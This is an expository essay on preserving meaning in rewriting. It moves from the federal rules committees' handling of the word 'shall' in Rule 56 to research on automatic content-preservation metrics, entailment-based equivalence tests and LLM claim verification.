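The civil committee's review missed a problem in Rule 56, one of the most important civil rules. Rule 56 governs summary judgment, in which a court decides a case without a trial because the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law entitles one side to win. From 1938, the rule provided that judgment "shall be rendered" in these circumstances.

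The style guidelines ruled out "shall" because drafters had used it to mean several different things. Gensler (2010), in *Must, Should, Shall*, reports that the civil rules contained almost 500 instances, 375 of which became "must". In Rule 56, which governs summary judgment, "must" seemed too rigid because the Supreme Court had indicated in 1948, and again in *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), that a judge could sometimes refuse summary judgment and hold a trial even when the conditions were met. "May" seemed too weak because the Court wrote in *Celotex v. Catrett* (1986) that the rule "mandates" summary judgment against a party who cannot support an essential part of its case. The committee chose "should" and explained in its note that courts would seldom use their discretion to refuse.

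The text passed every stage of review, and only one public comment directly addressed the new verb. In 2008, the committee proposed other amendments to Rule 56 and asked whether "should" was right. It received 48 written comments on the point and heard 25 witnesses. Lawyers for defendants, who often use summary judgment, mostly wanted "must", while lawyers for plaintiffs tended to defend "should". The scarcity of earlier comments had been poor evidence that the translation was correct. The same caution applies to the evidence rules, which drew 19 comments and only one general objection.

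Critics disagreed about what had changed. Some believed that "shall" had never allowed discretion and that "should" created it. Others thought that courts had always had a little discretion and that "should" exaggerated it. Brunet, co-author of a treatise on summary judgment, wrote that the new word "clearly adds a layer of discretion". Witnesses told the committee that some lawyers had already changed their bargaining positions and that courts would eventually accept the argument. Gensler, who sat on the committee, cites no decision in which a court had accepted it and considers it an open question whether the danger was as great as the critics claimed.

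The committee could not agree on either "must" or "should". In 2009 it concluded that "shall be rendered" had been a sacred phrase and voted unanimously to restore "shall". The amendment took effect in December 2010. The committee wrote in the accompanying note that removing the word had "created an unacceptable risk of changing the summary-judgment standard".

Kimble objected to the return of "shall", which most drafting experts consider ambiguous, but here the ambiguity was part of what the committee had to preserve. Courts had left open how much discretion judges had. Using "must" or "should" would have settled that question one way or the other, and could have changed the result of a case. The committee had recognised the same difficulty in Rule 59(a), which allowed new trials for reasons for which courts had "heretofore" granted them. It kept "heretofore" because nobody could establish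 whether the word meant before the rule was written or before it was applied.

In Rule 56, the committee mistakenly thought it knew what "shall" meant. Kimble's 2005 list of sacred phrases included the condition for summary judgment, "there is no genuine issue as to any material fact", but not "shall", the verb that told judges what to do when the condition was met. In 2010 the committee restored "shall" and replaced "issue" in the listed phrase with "dispute", which it found more accurate. It could change the phrase because the 2010 project was not limited to style.

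### Preserving meaning by declaration

The committees had a fallback for differences that their reviews missed. After each new civil rule, they added a note that the changes "are intended to be stylistic only". In the notes to the evidence rules, they added that they did not intend to change any ruling on admissibility. In effect, they asked readers to give the new words the old meaning. Most rewriters have to find new wording that matches the content of the original, but the committees could also announce that the new wording was to have the same content. Quine allowed for something like this when he exempted explicitly agreed abbreviations from his doubts about synonymy.

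A declaration that the meaning is unchanged works only if readers know about it, know the old meaning and are willing to apply it. Cooper expected fewer readers to satisfy these conditions over time. At first, lawyers would remember that the meaning was supposed to be the same and would consult the old text when in doubt, though some would exploit differences between the two texts to help their clients. Later, more and more readers would look only at the new text. His example is the rule that a denial must "fairly meet" the substance of an allegation. The draft replaced "meet" with "respond", and Cooper worried that the milder word would gradually weaken the rule despite the declaration, because "meet" suggests a head-on confrontation.

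Lawyers argued that the 2007 rewrite of Rule 56 had changed the standard, even though its note contained both the general declaration and a specific explanation of "should". The correction, which restored "shall", also relied on a declaration. Gensler insists that restoring the word gave judges exactly the discretion they had on 30 November 2007, "no more, no less", and warns that a lawyer who argues that the restoration itself removed discretion risks sanctions. But nobody had established how much discretion judges had on that date.

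Some critics rejected the whole project. Parker (2007) predicted disarray in the procedural system. A civil-procedure teacher writing for FindLaw was grateful for the clearer text but suspected that rewriting law without changing its meaning might be impossible, and saw no clear point in doing so even if it was possible. The second doubt seems weak, because readers can gain a great deal from a sentence they understand at the first attempt, even if its legal effect is unchanged. Cooper conceded that some meanings would change, but pointed out that courts reinterpret the rules anyway and thought the gain in clarity was worth the occasional slip.

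### What an AI rewriting an email lacks

The committees could judge a change by its effects because they had decades of court decisions showing how readers used the old words. An AI that rewrites an email rarely has such a record. If the sender writes "the usual terms", the recipient may know from earlier deals what that covers, but the AI would read it as a vague phrase that it could improve. Emails can contain sacred phrases too, but nobody has listed them. The sender could list them if she realises which of her phrases matter.

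A text-rewriting AI also has no experts checking its work for changes in meaning. Defence lawyers examined one verb in Rule 56 closely because their clients stood to lose by it, but nobody reads a draft email on the recipient's behalf. A second model could check for changes, as later sections discuss, but it may miss the same ones as the first. More time for review would help only partly, since most of the objections to "should" came after the new rule took effect and people had begun to use it. The committee could then correct the text for everyone, whereas the sender of an email may never learn that the recipient misunderstood it. The sender could attach the original and say that it takes precedence, but then the recipient has to read both.

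The AI has an advantage over the committees because it can ask the author what she meant. Most emails also have no opponent searching them for a second meaning. An AI can easily be given the committees' rule of keeping the old words when in doubt. But the committees settled most of their doubts by research, so the rule did not force them to leave most of the text unchanged. A rewriter that cannot do this research will either keep far more of the original wording or have to guess.

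## Style-transfer systems and scores of text similarity

Researchers who build automatic rewriters have to compare thousands of outputs from competing systems. They can't spend years on the job and let experts object to individual words, as the committees that rewrote the court rules did, so they need a score that a program can compute. They developed many of these scores for *style transfer*, the task of changing one attribute of a text, such as its formality or politeness, while keeping the rest. The field grew quickly from 2017, several years before people could ask a chatbot for a politer email.

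Researchers usually grade a style-transfer system on style strength (how clearly the output has the requested style), content preservation, and fluency (how natural the output sounds). A *content-preservation metric* is an automatic score that estimates how close M(y) is to M(x). Researchers have not agreed on how to compute it. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers, of which 66 measured content preservation automatically, using 35 different metrics. Researchers had checked only 15 of the 35 against human ratings.

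### How early systems separated style from content

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer in Text*, had a separate collection of sentences for each style, but no pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two styles. They started from an autoencoder, a neural network in which an encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from the list. They added a classifier that predicts the style from the list, and trained the encoder to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. If this training succeeds, the list contains no information about the style, and a decoder for the other style can turn the list into a new sentence.

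This design implicitly defines content as whatever remains of a sentence once nothing in it shows which collection it came from. The definition works only if the collections differ only in style. One task was to turn research paper titles into news headlines and back, but papers and news stories also differ in subject. The headline "luxury fashion takes on fitness technology" became the paper title "luxury fashion algorithms on fitness technology". In the other direction, a title about improving video shot in difficult light became a headline that mentioned a "google smartphone". Papers often mention algorithms and technology news often mentions Google, and nothing in the training data distinguished a typical topic from a typical way of writing.

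### Reviews with the opinion reversed

The second task was to turn positive product reviews into negative ones and vice versa. This task, called sentiment transfer, became the field's common benchmark, usually with Yelp reviews. It is convenient because customers attach star ratings to their reviews, so researchers get large collections of positive and negative text without labelling them by hand.

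Sentiment transfer changes what a review says. In one of Fu and colleagues' samples, a system turned "all came well sharpened and ready to go" into "all came around , they did not work". The customer's verdict is reversed, which is roughly what should happen by the benchmark's standards. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) defines content as whatever is unrelated to the attribute that the system is supposed to change. When that attribute is sentiment, the reviewer's opinion counts as style, though most people would call it the main point of the review.

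The benchmark therefore requires a system to keep the topic of a text and reverse its *stance*, the position it takes for or against something. A checker that rejected contradictions would reject most of the correct outputs. A metric that matches human ratings on this task cannot penalize a reversed opinion, so it is a poor tool for someone who wants to improve the wording of a complaint to a hotel.

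It is sometimes unclear what a correct output would be. In one of Mir and colleagues' examples, the reviewer wouldn't recommend a place until the management becomes friendlier and communicates better with residents. One system produced "highly recommend this place while living in tempe and management". The source doesn't mention Tempe, a city in Arizona, so this is clearly an error. But even a perfect system would have trouble, because the complaint about the management explains why the reviewer wouldn't recommend the place, and it would no longer explain anything if the output recommended it.

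### Four similarity scores and the committee sentence

Most content-preservation metrics measure how similar two texts are. Some compare the output with a human-written model answer, but most rewriting requests have no such answer, so the versions below compare the output y with the source x.

*BLEU*, a metric from machine translation, counts shared sequences of words:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

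Here pₙ is the proportion of n-word sequences in y that also occur in x, and BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the source. The word count in the first section already ranked the contradictory rewrite D ("The committee did not approve the budget on Tuesday") above the equivalent A ("It was Tuesday before the committee approved the budget"), so p₁ is 8/9 for D and 5/9 for A. Longer sequences widen the gap. D shares 6 of its 8 two-word sequences with the source, 5 of its 7 three-word sequences and 4 of its 6 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.75. A shares no three-word sequence with the source, so p₃ is zero, which makes the whole score zero. Rewrites B and C also score zero.

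BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of text, and programmers who apply it to single sentences often replace the zeros with small positive numbers. D still scores far higher with that change. These settings also make published scores hard to compare, and Ostheimer and colleagues found no style-transfer paper that specified them sufficiently.

*Word Mover's Distance* uses embeddings of individual words, so that replacing a word with a near-synonym costs little. It treats each text as a set of weights, one for each word, and finds the cheapest way to move the weights of x onto the words of y:

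WMD(x, y) = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · ‖e(xᵢ) − e(yⱼ)‖

Tᵢⱼ is the weight moved from word i of the source to word j of the rewrite, and e gives a word's embedding. To get from the source to D, we only have to move the weight of "until" to "on". To get to A, we have to move the weights of "did", "not", "approve" and "until". So D is closer to the source than A is, unless "until" and "on" are further apart than the four pairs for A combined. Many programs first delete very common words, and standard lists of these include "did", "not", "until" and "on". D and the source then consist of exactly the same words, so the distance between them is zero.

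*BERTScore* uses embeddings that depend on the surrounding words. For each word of the source, it finds the most similar word in the rewrite, and the average of these similarities is the recall R. The same calculation from the rewrite to the source gives the precision P, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). BERTScore recognises paraphrases better than BLEU does, but D should score very well because eight of its nine words also appear in the source, in nearly the same surroundings.

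The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings v and w is (v · w)/(‖v‖ ‖w‖), which equals 1 if v and w point in the same direction. Fu and colleagues embedded a sentence by taking the minimum, mean and maximum of its word embeddings in each dimension and joining the three results. None of these depends on word order, so "The committee blamed the mayor" and "The mayor blamed the committee" have a similarity of exactly 1. More recent embedding models take word order into account, but that does not show which differences matter to the author.

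### Early comparisons with human ratings

To test whether their score measured content preservation, Fu and colleagues sampled 200 pairs of titles, each made up of a source title and the output of one of their systems. Three people rated the similarity of each pair as 0, 1 or 2. The Spearman correlation between the average rating and the cosine score was 0.57. This coefficient measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation.

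Fu and colleagues call this a high correlation, but the score and the raters could still disagree about many individual sentences. The raters also judged whether two titles were similar, not whether the output kept everything it should. Fu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for reviews, where they deleted positive and negative words before computing the score.

Fu and colleagues also estimated the lowest score one could reasonably expect by pairing sentences at random. Random pairs averaged 0.609 in the title data and 0.863 in the review data. Someone who read the score as a percentage could therefore think that a review of a novel preserved most of the contents of a review of a knife. Fu and colleagues point out that their systems scored much higher than these baselines, which is evidence that the outputs kept something of the source, but not much evidence that they kept its meaning.

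They also found that style strength and content preservation were negatively correlated, and concluded that a system has to lose some content to change the style more. Part of this trade-off may come from the content-preservation score. An unchanged copy gets the best possible score, so even a change of style that keeps all the content lowers it.

Later comparisons did not settle which metric to use. According to Ostheimer and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found a high correlation between human ratings and BLEU computed against the source, while Pryzant and colleagues found a low correlation.

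### Masking the style words

Mir and colleagues recognised that BLEU gives a lower score to changes that the user asked for, so before comparing two texts, they replaced the style words in both with a placeholder. To find these words, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish positive from negative reviews and collected the words that most influenced its decisions, such as "mouthwatering" and "lackluster". In one example, "the girls up front" are incompetent in the input and amazing in the output, and the two texts are almost identical after masking.

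Masking made human ratings more consistent. Three raters judged 244 outputs from each of three systems, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.173 to 0.297. Even the higher figure is low, since 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The choice of automatic metric made only a modest difference. On masked texts, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.483 for Word Mover's Distance and 0.429 for BLEU, each with a margin of about 0.05.

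Deciding which words to mask is difficult. In Mir and colleagues' example, "dog" is an ordinary noun in "That is a man with a dog" and an insult in "That man is a dog", and a fixed list of words cannot distinguish the two uses. Mir and colleagues preferred a short list that misses some style words to a long one that masks content. They also expected any system to score lower on content preservation in tasks such as formality, where style words and content words are harder to tell apart.

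Even the cautious list includes words that carry a lot of meaning. In the review about the management, it marks both "n't" and "recommend" as style. That makes sense if the task is to reverse an opinion, but hiding "n't" in a committee's minutes would hide whether the committee approved the budget. People who rate masked texts cannot notice this problem because they never see the hidden words.

In effect, the list partly defines M, since everything except the listed words counts as content. Choosing the words therefore still requires deciding what content is. According to Ostheimer and colleagues, none of the other papers they reviewed had adopted masking.

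### Praise for a footballer

Early systems often produced broken sentences, which readers noticed at once. Systems based on large language models write fluently, and their additions can look like part of the style.

The Decoder describes how STYLL, a system that imitates the style of a sample text, rewrote a plain remark about the footballer Marco Verratti. The remark said that he was "practically untouchable", that he extended his contract every year or so and that his club, PSG, wouldn't sell him even for €100 million. STYLL's version called him a "legend" and the "bread and butter of the team". The original implies that the club values him highly, but it doesn't contain this praise.

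A probable cause is that STYLL tended to describe the target style with adjectives such as "sarcastic" and "opinionated", and a rewriter told to be opinionated needs an opinion to express. The University of Maryland method that The Decoder reports on more often used adjectives such as "technical" and "polished", which describe how a text is written more than what its author thinks.

The better method's own example can also be criticized. It turned the remark into "Dude, Verratti's basically locked in. PSG wouldn't even blink at a hundred mil", which omits the currency. The idiom is also ambiguous, since a club that doesn't blink at a sum could be unmoved by the offer or happy to accept it. A casual reader would probably consider the rewrite faithful, but a football agent might not.

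### A faithful bold rewrite against a timid one with an error

In *Mind the Style Gap*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) tested whether similarity scores can distinguish a change of style from a change of content. They argue that a metric has to take the requested style into account.

Changing "The food was great" to "The food was awful" is a success if the request was to make the review negative, but a serious error if the request was to make it more formal. A similarity score depends only on the two sentences, so it is the same in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

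Similarity also falls as the change of style grows. Suppose we make an email slightly more polite, then quite polite, then extremely polite, without losing any information. Each version typically shares fewer words with the source than the last, and its embedding moves further away, because very polite texts occur in different contexts from blunt ones. A small factual error lowers the score only a little, so once the style has changed enough, a faithful rewrite scores worse than one that barely changes the style but gets a fact wrong.

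Pauli and colleagues built a test set of 500 items around this situation. They generated 400 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 for each of four styles (catchy, polite, persuasive and formal). For politeness, the model first wrote impolite sentences from emails, then rewrote each one twice, once to be very polite and once to be just a bit more polite. Finally, it inserted an error into the slightly politer version by replacing or omitting some key information, or adding a short detail, with as few other changes as possible. Pauli and colleagues built the other 100 items by hand, half for sentiment and half for removing toxic language.

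An invented example has the same structure:

| Text | Source words kept | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source: "You're late with the report. Send it by Friday." | 9 of 9 | |
| Bold: "I would be most grateful if you could let me have the overdue report by Friday." | 4 of 9 | kept |
| Timid: "You're late with the report. Please send it by Monday." | 8 of 9 | wrong day |

Five people rated the items for content and style on a scale from 1 to 5. Their instructions said that a rewrite must not drop important information, invent anything or mix up facts, unless the requested change requires it. Agreement on content was 0.768 overall, where 1 would be perfect. It was lowest for politeness, at 0.645, and highest for formality, at 0.817. Perhaps politeness is harder because a polite request often sounds less urgent, and raters have to decide whether the urgency was part of the content.

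Pauli and colleagues then compared eight metrics with human ratings, on older data and on the new set. Besides BLEU, BERTScore and cosine similarity, they tested METEOR, which counts overlapping words more flexibly than BLEU; BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of similarity; and QuestEval, which compares the answers that two texts give to generated questions. They also tested their own metric and asked a large language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, for a rating. The table shows average Pearson correlations for the older data and the overall correlation for the new set. A negative value means that rewrites that people rated higher tended to get lower scores from the metric.

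| Metric | Older data, system outputs | Older data, human-written rewrites | New test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, asked for a rating | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Pauli and colleagues' metric (8B) | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
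| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

BERTScore had the best average on the older system outputs but is nearly useless on the new set, where the values for cosine similarity and METEOR are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sentiment items have the most extreme values, −0.50 for cosine similarity and −0.82 for BLEU, so a checker would have done better on those items by choosing the rewrite with the lower BLEU score.

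The test set was designed to be hard for similarity scores. It includes rewrites that change the style a lot but keep the content correct, and rewrites that change little but introduce errors. The correlations on it do not estimate how often BLEU would mislead someone in ordinary use, but they show that good results on older data did not guarantee that the metrics measured content.

### Why similarity scores did well on older data

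Pauli and colleagues suggest that in the older data, successful outputs happened to be very similar to their sources and unsuccessful ones very different. Early systems that worked often changed a word or two, and those that failed often garbled the whole sentence. Scores that measured only similarity therefore agreed with human judgments of content preservation.

We can reproduce this with the committee sentence. Suppose a test contains an unchanged copy, rewrite A, and nonsense like that of early systems, such as "The committee and smartphone for conflict together wrong". They share 9, 5 and 2 words with the original. Anyone would rank the three texts in the same order, so word overlap passes the test perfectly. Adding D, which shares 8 words, ruins the result, even though word overlap is still calculated the same way.

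The human-written rewrites in the older data, by contrast, contained few serious mistakes for the metrics to detect, because skilled writers seldom make gross errors.

The old metrics may have been adequate for ranking systems by their average scores, which is mostly what researchers used them for. On Mir and colleagues' data, BLEU's ranking of the systems was slightly closer to the human raters' ranking than Llama 3's was. But someone who asks for a better version of one email needs a correct judgement about that email, and a metric's ability to rank systems by average score does little to ensure one. Newer metrics also call for caution, because a high correlation with human ratings is evidence about the kind of text tested, and rewriters keep producing new kinds.

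### Scores that depend on the requested style

Pauli and colleagues' own metric builds on *token likelihood*, the probability that a language model assigns to each successive token of a text. A token is a word or part of a word. For a source x, a requested style s and a rewrite y with T tokens, the basic quantity is

L(y | x, s) = (1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

We give a model the source and the requested style s, and measure the probability it assigns to each token of the rewrite. "I would be most grateful" is improbable as a plain repetition of a blunt email but quite probable as a very polite version of it. "Monday" is improbable in any style if the source has "Friday". Conditioning on s therefore means that the score penalizes changes less when the style explains them. Pauli and colleagues compute their metric with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, prompted as systems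 that can repeat, paraphrase or restyle sentences while preserving unrelated content.

On the new test set, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.57 for the larger version and 0.47 for the smaller one. Both beat every similarity score, and Pauli and colleagues report that the method also beats asking a model of similar size for a rating. The method failed on the sentiment items, where the correlation was close to zero. Likelihood is also an indirect measure of faithfulness, because an accurate but unusual phrase lowers it and one wrong word in a long rewrite has little effect on the average.

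Asking Llama 3 directly worked much better, with a correlation of 0.82 overall and at least 0.72 for every style. The prompt names the requested style, states that content unrelated to it should stay the same, and asks for a rating from 1 to 5. The paper's appendix lists an 8-billion-parameter model under the heading for the 70-billion one, which is probably a mistake. Across different wordings of the prompt, the correlation stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 on the new set. On Mir and colleagues' older data, it was 0.36 with the main prompt and 0.17 with another, compared with 0.50 for BLEU. Low agreement among the original raters may partly explain these weaker results.

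*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares metrics with human judgements of sentiment transfer and detoxification in English, Hindi and Bengali. It finds that language-model judges and some metrics borrowed from other tasks are more informative than the established style-transfer metrics.

Much stronger models have appeared since Llama 3 came out in 2024, and they would probably catch more of the substituted days and omitted facts in Pauli and colleagues' test. It is less clear how well any judge handles rewrites like B, which drops the hint that the committee was late. The test uses single sentences, each with one deliberately inserted error. B has no such error, and human raters would probably disagree about it.

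The success of these judges also depends on the definition of content they are given. The raters and Llama 3 received the name of the style and the rule that only content unrelated to it had to stay the same, so they had to decide what was unrelated. That is fairly easy for "more formal" but harder for "more persuasive", since a new argument makes a text more persuasive and also adds to what it says. Pauli and colleagues concede that one could reasonably count a radical change of style as some loss of content, as long as it weighs less than an error unrelated to the style.

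A rewrite is even harder to judge when the request is "improve the wording", because that names no style and almost any change could count as an improvement or as an unrequested alteration. If the columnist from the first section asks for a livelier version, a judge could accept "dragged its feet" as lively wording or reject it as added blame. To use a metric conditioned on the style, the user has to say which changes she wants, and people often ask for a rewrite because they cannot say that precisely.

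## Tests by inference and by reconstruction

A rewrite can contradict its source and still get a high similarity score. Some researchers instead define content by what people or systems can work out from a text. On this view, a rewrite keeps the content if the same conclusions follow from both versions, or if someone can rebuild the original from the rewrite.

### Entailment in both directions

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, needed a test for sameness of meaning in order to catch made-up answers. They reasoned that a language model that doesn't know the answer to a question will tend to answer differently each time. They therefore put each question to a model ten times and checked whether the answers agreed. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words, so they first had to group the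 answers by meaning:

1. The first answer forms a group of its own.
2. A second model compares each later answer with one member of each existing group. It receives the question and both answers, and reports whether the first answer entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. It then makes the same comparison in the other direction.
3. If the model reports entailment in both directions, the answer joins the group. An answer that fits no group starts a new one.
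4. The *semantic entropy* is −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. It is zero if all the answers share one group, and it grows as they spread out.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this measure had a 79% chance of ranking a random correct answer as more certain than a random wrong one. The chance was 69% for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The grouping was therefore good enough to be useful, though not necessarily right for every group.

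Steps 2 and 3 can also compare a rewrite with its source. They are an automated version of the philosophers' criterion that two sentences must be true in the same possible worlds. The committee sentences give these results:

| Rewrite | Does the source entail it? | Does it entail the source? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: "It was Tuesday before the committee approved the budget." | yes | yes |
| B: "The committee approved the budget on Tuesday." | if the date is entailed | if the delay is only suggested |
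| C: "The committee dragged its feet and only passed the budget on Tuesday." | no | yes |
| D: "The committee did not approve the budget on Tuesday." | no | no |

D fails in both directions, although it ranked first on the similarity scores. C entails the source, but the source doesn't entail C, so the rewriter has added something. If the source entailed the rewrite but the rewrite didn't entail the source, the rewriter would have left something out.

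B passes only if the date counts as entailed and the delay does not. As the section on philosophy noted, the date follows on Karttunen's analysis but not on Condoravdi's. Even on Karttunen's analysis (summarised in *Liminal Until*, Condoravdi and Francez 2018), the date follows only from what the source asserts and presupposes together. A judge that looks for entailments therefore has to decide whether to include what the source presupposes.

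In the other direction, if we assume that a committee approves a budget only once, B guarantees that there was no earlier approval. But the source also conveys that the approval could have come sooner, and B doesn't, so B fails if we require it to guarantee that too.

Specialists also disagree about such sentences. *Against Stativizing Neg, Expletive Neg and NPI-Until*, a 2011 linguistics paper, discusses whether "John didn't arrive until 2pm" entails that John arrived. It reports that judgments in the literature are "far from consistent", although it treats "so we just gave up and left" as an awkward continuation.

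Two-way entailment can also be too strict for some purposes. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the procedure put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. They thought the difference probably didn't matter in that context, but it would matter in a contract.

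The procedure compares a new answer with only one member of each group. This is safe only if sameness of meaning is transitive, meaning that if x means the same as y, and y the same as z, then x means the same as z. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) replaces entailment with a language model that judges similarity by a standard chosen for each task, and allows for judgments that may not be transitive. It puts two texts in the same group whenever a chain of similar texts connects them. Grouping texts this way could go wrong when a user asks for several rounds of improvement. A lenient judge might accept each step from A to "It was Tuesday before the committee finally approved the budget", then to "The committee finally got round to approving the budget on Tuesday", and then to C, even though the steps together introduce blame.

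Automatic judges of entailment also make mistakes unrelated to such subtleties. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with those of a human annotator. Two-way entailment scored between about 0.6 and 0.9 on several measures where 1 is perfect agreement, and a method based on embeddings did about as well.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, report worse results for models trained specifically to detect entailment. They collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29. Embeddings made the opposite error, averaging 0.91 for pairs in which one answer contradicted the other. Hoche and colleagues designed these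 tests to expose weaknesses that their own method addresses, and the 0.29 figure doesn't apply to general language models asked about entailment. Farquhar and colleagues chose one of these general models, GPT-3.5, as their judge because it agreed well with human raters.

### Asking both texts the same questions

Two-way entailment works best for sentences that make a single statement. On a whole page, one missing detail makes the test fail, and the result doesn't show which detail is missing. Farquhar and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they tested biographies of 21 people. They broke the biographies into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. They then compared each claim with new answers to those questions.

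The same idea gives a test for rewrites. A program generates questions from the source, answers them from both the source and the rewrite, and compares the answers. QuestEval, one of the metrics that did poorly in the previous section, is of this type. Questions from the source can reveal omissions, but the program also needs questions from the rewrite to find additions. "When did the committee approve the budget?" gets the answer "Tuesday" from A, B and C alike. To catch C, the program has to ask how the committee behaved, and the source alone would not prompt that question.

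B is harder to catch because it omits something the source only implied. The program would have to generate a question about whether the approval could have come sooner. A question generator that works from explicit claims probably wouldn't, so B would pass. The program also has to compare the answers, and deciding whether "Tuesday" and "by Tuesday" mean the same thing is the original problem on a smaller scale. It is usually easier for short answers, since two answers to one question can differ in fewer ways than two pages can.

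Hoche and colleagues defined sameness of meaning relative to a question. They trained an encoder that takes a question and an answer and returns an embedding, so the similarity of two answers depends on the question. For training data, they sampled many answers to each question from a Llama model, and a second model marked them as correct or incorrect. They assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing and that a correct answer never means the same as an incorrect one. Training moved the embeddings of correct answers closer together and those of incorrect answers away from them.

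When Hoche and colleagues put this encoder into existing methods for detecting unreliable answers, results improved in 120 of 126 test settings. This is good evidence that a judge of sameness does better when it knows what question the texts are meant to answer. But the training also teaches the encoder to ignore whatever doesn't bear on that question. If the question is when the committee approved the budget, B and C are both correct, so the encoder should learn to treat the blame in C as a difference of wording. A request to improve an email comes with no such question, so somebody has to supply the list, as with the purpose-relative standard in the section on philosophy.

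### Stable disagreement about entailment

People who build these judges usually collect human labels and treat the majority or average as the truth. They seldom use the logical definition of entailment. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) describes a looser definition as standard, in which one text entails another if a typical reader of the first would infer that the second is most likely true. By that definition, the source entails that the approval came on Tuesday, however linguists classify the inference. Some researchers wanted the labels to distinguish entailments from implicatures, but the field mostly followed those who wanted tasks that felt natural to untrained people.

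Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether using only the majority label loses information. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people per pair how likely the second sentence was, given the first. The raters answered on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

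Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reasoned that if disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the true answer. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one limited to a single bell curve and one allowed several. For most pairs, the two models predicted the ten set aside equally well. Where they differed, the model with several curves was nearly always better, so new raters split along the same lines as the earlier ones. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that about 20% of the examples had a substantial second cluster. The disagreements also persisted when raters saw different amounts of context.

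The 20% figure comes from a deliberately varied sample, so we can't apply it directly to rewrites. The instructions were also brief, and some raters may have differed in how they understood the task rather than the sentences. Even so, the result undermines the usual remedy of collecting more labels. If a fifth of readers consistently find a criticism in the source and the rest don't, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that fraction. Training a rewriter on the majority label would still allow it to delete the criticism.

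Later work mostly accepts this. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020) treats disagreement as a property of the population of readers, not as individual carelessness. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes writing out the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence before classifying what follows from each. That should help with sentences that have two distinct senses, but less with "not until", where readers may understand the sentence the same way and still differ about how much it commits the writer to.

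*X-PARADE* (2023) shows the same difficulty in paragraphs. Its annotators compared paragraphs in different languages and marked information as the same, inferable or new. Some marked information as new because they missed a chain of reasoning that others found. Some thought an inference so direct that they marked the information as the same. The team settled on a generous rule that counts information as inferable if someone has reason to infer it. Under that rule, even C's "dragged its feet" could be acceptable if a reader infers from the source that the committee was slow.

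### Scientific claims under everyday polishing

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to scientific claims when researchers ask a language model to polish them. The claims in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* come from a dataset that pairs each claim with two images of a table or figure. One image supports the claim and the other, an altered copy, refutes it. A *verifier* is a model that takes the claim and one image and classifies the image as supporting or refuting the claim. Wu and colleagues used 11 openly available verifiers with 2 to 38 billion parameters.

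A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the claims in response to five kinds of request: correct the grammar, improve the fluency, match the style of a conference, appeal to reviewers, and adopt a more cautious tone. Each request had five variants. Wu and colleagues added the instruction "you must not alter the factual content of the text" to all of them and told the model to make only stylistic and decorative changes.

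They ran each verifier ten times on every claim and image, and used the share of runs that ended in "support" as its support probability. The table shows the average changes for Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate verifier on the original claims.

| Request | Change when the image supports the claim (0.782 before) | Change when the image refutes it (0.198 before) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the grammar | +0.001 | +0.015 |
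| Improve the fluency | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Match a conference's style | −0.027 | +0.002 |
| Appeal to reviewers | −0.065 | −0.012 |
| Adopt a cautious tone | +0.049 | +0.061 |

The cautious rewrites raised the support probability for all 11 verifiers, by 0.018 to 0.062 when the image supported the claim and by 0.024 to 0.090 when the image refuted it. Rewrites meant to appeal to reviewers lowered the probability for supporting images, significantly for six verifiers. Wu and colleagues consider the effects of the other three requests negligible. Correcting the grammar did produce statistically significant shifts for six verifiers when the image refuted the claim, but none was larger than 0.026.

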